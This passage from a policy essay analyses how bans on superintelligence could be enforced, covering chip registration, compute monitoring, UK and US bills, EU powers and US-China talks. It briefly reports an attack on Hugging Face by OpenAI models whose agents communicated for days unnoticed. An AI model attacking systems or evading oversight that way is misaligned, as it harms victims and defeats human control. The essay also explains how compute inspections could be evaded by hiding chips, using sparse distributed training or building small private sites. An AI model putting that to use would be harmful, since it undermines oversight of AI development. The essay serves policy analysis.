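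Scher hopes that most owners of small clusters would obey a law requiring registration. Eight H100s cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000, so the owners are mostly companies, which tend to obey such laws. But he considers small data centres hard to verify, and worries that governments would move some chips elsewhere before inspectors arrived. If the owner of 100,000 H100s hid just 1% of them, those thousand chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months.

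If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on, which may be difficult even for the developer. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the agents in the Hugging Face attack communicated for several days without anyone noticing.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues say monitoring starts with establishing whether a site is running existing models or training new ones. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but Scher describes the work as early-stage.

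The chips could report on their own activity, which would give inspectors the most detail. But the chips' owner might be a government with the time and skill to tamper with them, and current chips aren't secure enough to resist that.

Inspectors could instead limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. Groups that train a model together must keep exchanging what they have learned, whereas a group that answers customers' questions mostly sends text. Suppose two groups are training a 100-billion-parameter model, each number takes up two bytes, and the link between them carries one gigabit (0.125 gigabytes) per second. Then:

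- The data in each exchange is 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes.
- The time per exchange is 200 ÷ 0.125 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

With one exchange per training step, a hundred thousand exchanges would take five years, while an answer of a few kilobytes would cross the same link almost instantly. But a method that needed only one exchange every 500 steps would cut the five years to less than four days. Such methods already work on smaller models, which is probably one reason MIRI's draft restricts research on training across scattered sites.

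The owner could also log its computations and let inspectors repeat a sample of them elsewhere. If the results match, the rest of the log is probably accurate. However, the inspectors would need some of the owner's code and data, which a company would be reluctant to give to a rival country.

All these methods work only on chips that inspectors know about, and they do little to enforce a ban on research. Scher suggests enforcing a research ban through interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and auditors inside companies, but he calls this a "kitchen sink approach" and isn't sure it would work. His doubts deserve some weight because he supports a ban.

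### The British bill's powers

Under clause 12 of ControlAI's draft superintelligence bill, the home secretary could designate anyone who produces, supplies or controls AI computing in the UK, giving priority to providers with a large national share. A designated provider would have to record who its customers are, how much computing each one gets and, as far as it knows, what they use it for. It would also have to report its total capacity and largest customers regularly. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that someone was using its computers to break the law.

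Banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering, but they can see their customers' payments, while a cloud company usually can't see what its customers are computing. If the household company gave "robot training" as its purpose, the cloud company would have little reason to doubt it. Under Clause 12, the government would know who has the chips, but nobody would have to report individual training runs.

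Clauses 23 and 24 encourage insiders to supply the missing information. The self-reporting scheme would cover accidents and also reduce the liability of anyone who gave useful evidence about another offender before coming under investigation. Ministers would have to provide anonymous channels for whistleblowers, make retaliation against them a crime, and grant immunity to those who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

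A junior engineer may find it hard to show that they took such steps. A more serious flaw is that the immunity covers only prosecutions "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement, while the offence of developing superintelligence is in a different part. Read literally, the clause would let a court imprison an engineer for life for working on a project they had reported. The drafters surely didn't intend this, and Parliament could correct it by changing "Part" to "Act".

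The home secretary could then use the following powers:

| Power | When the home secretary could use it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (clause 25) | The person has duties under clauses 12 or 13, or there are reasonable grounds to suspect a development offence | None stated |
| Suspension notice (clause 26) | The person has probably broken the law or is likely to, and the work might contribute to superintelligence | Whatever the notice specifies |
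| Preservation notice (clause 27) | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation | Whatever the notice specifies |
| Emergency direction (clause 29) | A precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level, even if nobody has broken the law | Six months, renewable |

Clause 28 would oblige the company to assist. The two-year maximum sentence for ignoring an emergency direction would apply to the other measures too.

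Inspectors could demand documents, copy data and test AI systems without a warrant. For a company with duties under the draft bill, they might not need grounds for suspicion. The bill defines an AI system so broadly that many ordinary software firms could face inspections. Inspectors could not enter a building that people use mainly as a home, which protects privacy but would also put a project in someone's spare bedroom out of their reach.

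Emergency directions have better safeguards than suspension notices. The home secretary would have to consider less restrictive measures and could renew a direction only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. A suspension notice could last for years without such a review. The draft provides no appeal against either measure, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which judges mainly decide whether the minister acted lawfully.

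### A power to shut down data centres

Sobel had already tried to add a narrower power to a government bill. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down a data centre, or an AI system in it, as a last resort. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, hold regular drills, and take steps to prevent a recurrence before restarting. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

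Andrea Miotti, whose group backed the amendment, said it would also help in cases where the government believed someone was developing superintelligence on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text doesn't really support this. The power would apply only if an AI system had already helped to compromise important networks in a way that posed a catastrophic risk, and only if the system was available to many people in the UK or to essential services. An unreleased model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack would probably not have met the availability condition, however dangerous it was.

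The Commons debated the bill on 16 June 2026 and passed it without the amendment. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments MPs voted on, and NC12 is not among them.

Remote shutdowns also call for caution. In the same debate, one MP mentioned that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which might have let someone disable their public transport. If every data centre had a shutdown mechanism, attackers would try to use it. A drill might reveal that the mechanism didn't work, but not necessarily that someone else could also operate it.

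Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords, but the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). Yet by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

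On 12 October the government also promised to look at ways of identifying and reporting near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it proposed its own amendment on AI incidents, with detailed regulations to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

Smith (2026) objected in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for refusal. She also objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause. By her account, the law could apply to a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model. These powers resemble ControlAI's inspections, but they might not cover a model that only its developer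 uses.

### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission has the clearest existing powers over developers of general-purpose models. It gained them on 2 August 2026 and issued its first binding requests for information that month. It can fine a provider that refuses to answer or gives misleading information. It can also evaluate a model, require measures against a serious systemic risk, and restrict the model's sale or order the provider to withdraw it from the market.

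These powers work best against companies that the Commission already knows about and that want to sell in Europe. A request for information may reveal a badly run safety test, but it will not reveal a secret computing cluster, and the AI Act does not create a register of chips.

The British cyber bill would create something closer to a list of data centres, though its purpose is to protect them from attack. The minister explained in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026) that operators would have to give regulators details such as their names and addresses under that clause. According to Mondaq, the bill covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. If each eight-chip server uses 10 kilowatts, a private site just below the 10-megawatt threshold could hold almost 8,000 H100s and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about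 a month. A government using this list to monitor AI training would need a lower threshold for private sites.

### Are the visible runs enough?

Supporters of compute limits argue that governments need to inspect only a small number of sites. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. If nobody can build superintelligence without them, inspectors can ignore almost every university and robotics company. This is a good argument in 2026, at least in countries that allow inspections.

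Critics reply that better training methods will make dangerous work possible at sites too small for inspectors to detect. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a job that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 1,200 in four years, not many more than the thousand hidden chips in the earlier example. Even someone who accepts the danger might refuse to let a government inspect ever smaller sites, especially if that government could use the power against its critics.

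The critics are probably right that training a model to a given level of ability will take less computing power over time, but nobody knows how quickly the amount will fall. A useful test would be to train the best possible model with 10²³ FLOP every year and measure how well it hacks or does AI research. Inspecting big data centres could be enough for a long time if these models stayed many years behind the largest ones. If the gap shrank to a few months, a law based on those inspections would soon miss the most important work.

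Governments could also test the inspections. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a monitored data centre, or a small cluster somewhere else in the country, while another team tried to find it. If the second team repeatedly missed violations involving a thousand chips, the case for relying on compute limits would be much weaker. Catching them would be less conclusive, because a hostile government would have more time and money to hide its chips than the team in the exercise.

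## Whether one country's law can work alone

Even a country that found every forbidden project on its own territory could not enter a data centre in another country without permission. Opponents of national restrictions think this defeats the purpose of such laws, because the work would move abroad, rivals would carry on, and the country that stopped would lose its safety and its influence over what others build.

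### The race argument

President Trump sees AI as a race. In September 2026 he boasted that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and promised to keep the lead, Roll Call reports. He also told the UN that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) warns that an American ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for its own laboratories "to continue at the frontier". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so Bessent was wrong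 to claim also that any AI attack people see comes from Chinese models.

Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British bill, rejects the race argument's assumption that the winner could control what it had built. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that a superintelligence would endanger the country that built it as much as everyone else, and would not be "a weapon a country could possess and wield". If he is right, winning the race is no safer than losing it, and a country that stops gives up only the benefits of the less dangerous systems it would have built on the way.

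Sobel's reply works better for a ban on superintelligence than for a pause on all large training runs. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's computers can be very useful to an army while remaining under control. The Sanders and Casar pause would stop the United States from developing the next such model, but China could still develop one.

### How much time would a lone ban buy?

Supporters of an American ban can reply that the United States hosts the leading developers and most of the known AI computing power, so stopping those developers would slow the most advanced AI development. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters, so the best freely available models lag by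 roughly the same amount.

More recent judgements, including Amodei's, fit that estimate. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

How long a ban would delay superintelligence depends on the lag and on how fast the follower moves once the leader has stopped. Suppose the United States stops permanently when superintelligence is three years of work away, and China is seven months behind. If China's speed is a fraction *s* of the speed at which the United States was moving, China gets there after:

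(7 + 36) ÷ *s* months

| China's speed after the ban | Passes the last American model after | Reaches superintelligence after | Delay compared with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 43 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 57 months | 21 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 86 months | 50 months |

The three years and the speeds are invented, but the table shows that the follower's speed matters much more than its current lag. There are good reasons to expect China to slow down. Its developers could no longer distil new American models or copy new American methods, and they have far fewer advanced chips. But American researchers who lost their jobs might move to China or a third country, and Beijing might spend more once it saw a chance to lead. Nobody has measured what the net effect would be.

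A temporary pause is riskier for the country that pauses. After a one-year American pause, China would be five months ahead if it had continued at full speed, and still about a month behind if it had moved at half speed.

A British ban would delay the development of advanced AI much less, because the largest training runs take place elsewhere. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American owner could move the banned work to California.

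### What the bills could reach abroad

Clause 38 of ControlAI's draft would let developers avoid the law by moving all their work abroad, because nobody commits an offence solely through work done wholly outside the UK. A substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place in the UK. A laboratory in London that wrote the code for a training run in Texas might well commit an offence. So might a foreign executive who directed work in London, and a court could consider who approved the funding or allocated the chips.

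The draft includes diplomatic duties meant to make up for this. Clause 32 would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to get other countries to join. Clause 33 would require at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and talks with the other members of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft lets the home secretary decide whether to talk to China, which is strange because no worldwide ban could work without China.

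A home secretary could fulfil the duty in clause 32 by asking other governments, even without success. Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own. In case it doesn't, clause 34 requires plans for the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services to respond if someone abroad seems likely to build a superintelligence. It also requires an exercise of these plans every six months.

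The MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in September want him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing", Stan reports. The effort would start from a poor position because, according to Forkast, all the G20's members endorsed principles that same month that advise against new regulators specifically for AI.

The American bill also pairs a ban at home with efforts abroad. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The new AI department would work with the State Department on the agreements. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so the bill would need express wording to stop an American company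 from training a forbidden model in a region such as the Gulf.

The bill's prospects may have improved a little since September. Common Dreams reports that its sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats retook Congress, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Republicans suffered losses in the November midterms. But Trump can veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

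### Should an agreement come first?

Casar acknowledged that some people, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered with the objection to voluntary commitments described earlier, which is a good argument against leaving the decision to companies but doesn't address what China would do. He comes closer to addressing other countries in the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, where he says the bill pushes for agreements "so that no one, anywhere" builds AI too powerful to control. He would therefore start the ban and the negotiations together.

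The House of Lords debated the reverse order on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt asked the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hansard (2026) records a range of objections:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under Trump and would probably obstruct others.
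- Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and a consultation that would consider forcing companies to open their models to safety tests.
- Lord Markham objected to a "one-sided moratorium" that tied Britain's hands while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

Lord Markham's examples are weak. He thinks superintelligence would need fewer resources than nuclear weapons and be easier to hide, but training a frontier model in 2026 takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which al-Qaeda does not have. Al-Qaeda could become dangerous by stealing or downloading somebody else's model, but a moratorium in the countries that build the best models would make that less likely. China supports his argument much better.

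Lord Clement-Jones offered the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as proof that countries can agree quickly. The main producers joined early, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it, although he claimed that they all signed it within two years. Companies also had substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, whereas people who want what superintelligence promises have no obvious substitute for it.

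Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, neither accepted the moratorium nor expressly rejected it. She defended regulating most AI at the point of use through existing regulators, and declined to speculate about new legislation. She called international collaboration essential and mentioned that Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates a ten-country network on testing AI. But she also argued that Britain's resilience depends on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world". That argument is a milder version of the race argument, and it doesn't address Lord Hunt's fear that the competitors might all lose control.

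History gives some support to acting first. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. A country that has already stopped can at least ask others to do the same without hypocrisy. But the Soviet Union cheated on that treaty, and the weapons Nixon gave up were of doubtful military use. An American president who stopped frontier AI would be giving up technology valuable to both the military and the economy.

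Acting first could also weaken the United States in negotiations, because China would have less reason to offer something in return for a concession it already has. Congress could instead pass a ban that takes effect once China adopts a similar one. This would preserve US bargaining power and show that the offer was serious, but frontier development would continue in the meantime, and a president who disliked the ban could avoid negotiating.

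Domestic law probably has to come before more modest agreements between countries. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, points out that the United States and China would each need to require their own companies to report serious AI incidents before the two governments could warn each other about them. Existing American reporting laws might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

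### Chips as leverage

The United States could use chip exports to put pressure on countries that refuse to join a ban. The Sanders data centre bill would do this by forbidding exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, a tier below the best. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. If so, the controls could keep China's speed in the table above well below 100%.

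But Bessent also reported that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. A threat to stop selling China chips has little force if China hardly wants them. The United States could offer better chips in return for an agreement, but they would give China more computing power to use in breaking it. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rules, and that China could again restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium.

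The present controls also have a purpose other than safety, which is to protect America's technological lead. A bill described by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) would require officials to certify that chip exports to adversaries do not harm that lead. As long as this is the aim, Beijing can reasonably see the controls as a way to keep China behind, and will be reluctant to accept them as part of a safety agreement. The controls would be easier to defend if American companies had stopped development too.

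### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November. China described the talks as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and was politely noncommittal about the White House's name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

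The US and Chinese governments want different things from global rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called for the UN to have a central role. Trump had rejected something close to this at the UN a week earlier. Bessent suggested narrower subjects, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. By November the plans also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

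Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, Frudd reports. His remarks were warmer than his September speech, but at the same summit he again opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

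It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session in November. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Neither government has announced any limit on developing AI, and McGuire suspects that September's modest results were close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

### Robots have a different leader

China leads in making humanoid robots. Its manufacturers built more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, Global Times reports. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies worldwide shipped about 13,000 in 2025, including roughly 5,000 from China's AgiBot and about 150 each from Tesla and Figure. An American ban on developing humanoids would therefore barely slow world production, while Chinese restrictions, such as the proposed ethics standard and the new export licences, could affect most of it.

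American general-purpose AI models can now control robots built in China, as Astra did with the Unitree humanoid. An American pause on frontier models might therefore slow the development of the most capable robots everywhere, at least until Chinese models caught up.

A country acting alone can also protect its people from most robots, because a household humanoid can injure only people near it. Banning unsafe humanoids and stopping them at the border makes a country's families safer even if every other country allows them. The invented company could escape an American ban on development by moving to Shenzhen, but it would then need special approval to sell its new model in the United States. Armed robots are an exception, since an enemy could bring them across the border, and a country that gave them up alone would take a military risk. Border controls also offer much less protection against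 a frontier model that can break into computers from anywhere.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be how fast Chinese developers move when American ones slow down. The voluntary delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 are a small test. If Chinese models catch up by about as much time as the American ones lose, a ban in the United States alone would delay advanced AI by little more than China's present lag. If Chinese progress slows too, Chinese developers depend on American ones, and a ban would cause a much longer delay. A few weeks is probably too short to tell, because the gap has varied by ten months since 2023. Growth in China's production of advanced chips would show how long export controls could keep China behind.

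The United States could learn more about China's intentions by proposing that both countries stop training runs above an agreed size for 90 days, with inspectors at the largest sites. If China refused, or if inspectors caught it cheating, the race argument would be much stronger. If China complied, opponents of restriction could no longer assume that China would never stop, although 90 days of compliance would not prove that it would obey a permanent ban.

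Neither test would show whether the winner of the race could control a superintelligence. Finding that out would take much better evidence about alignment, and the answer matters more than the size of anyone's lead. Letting a rival build such a system first would be a serious mistake if developers could reliably control it, but otherwise a country would gain nothing by building it first.
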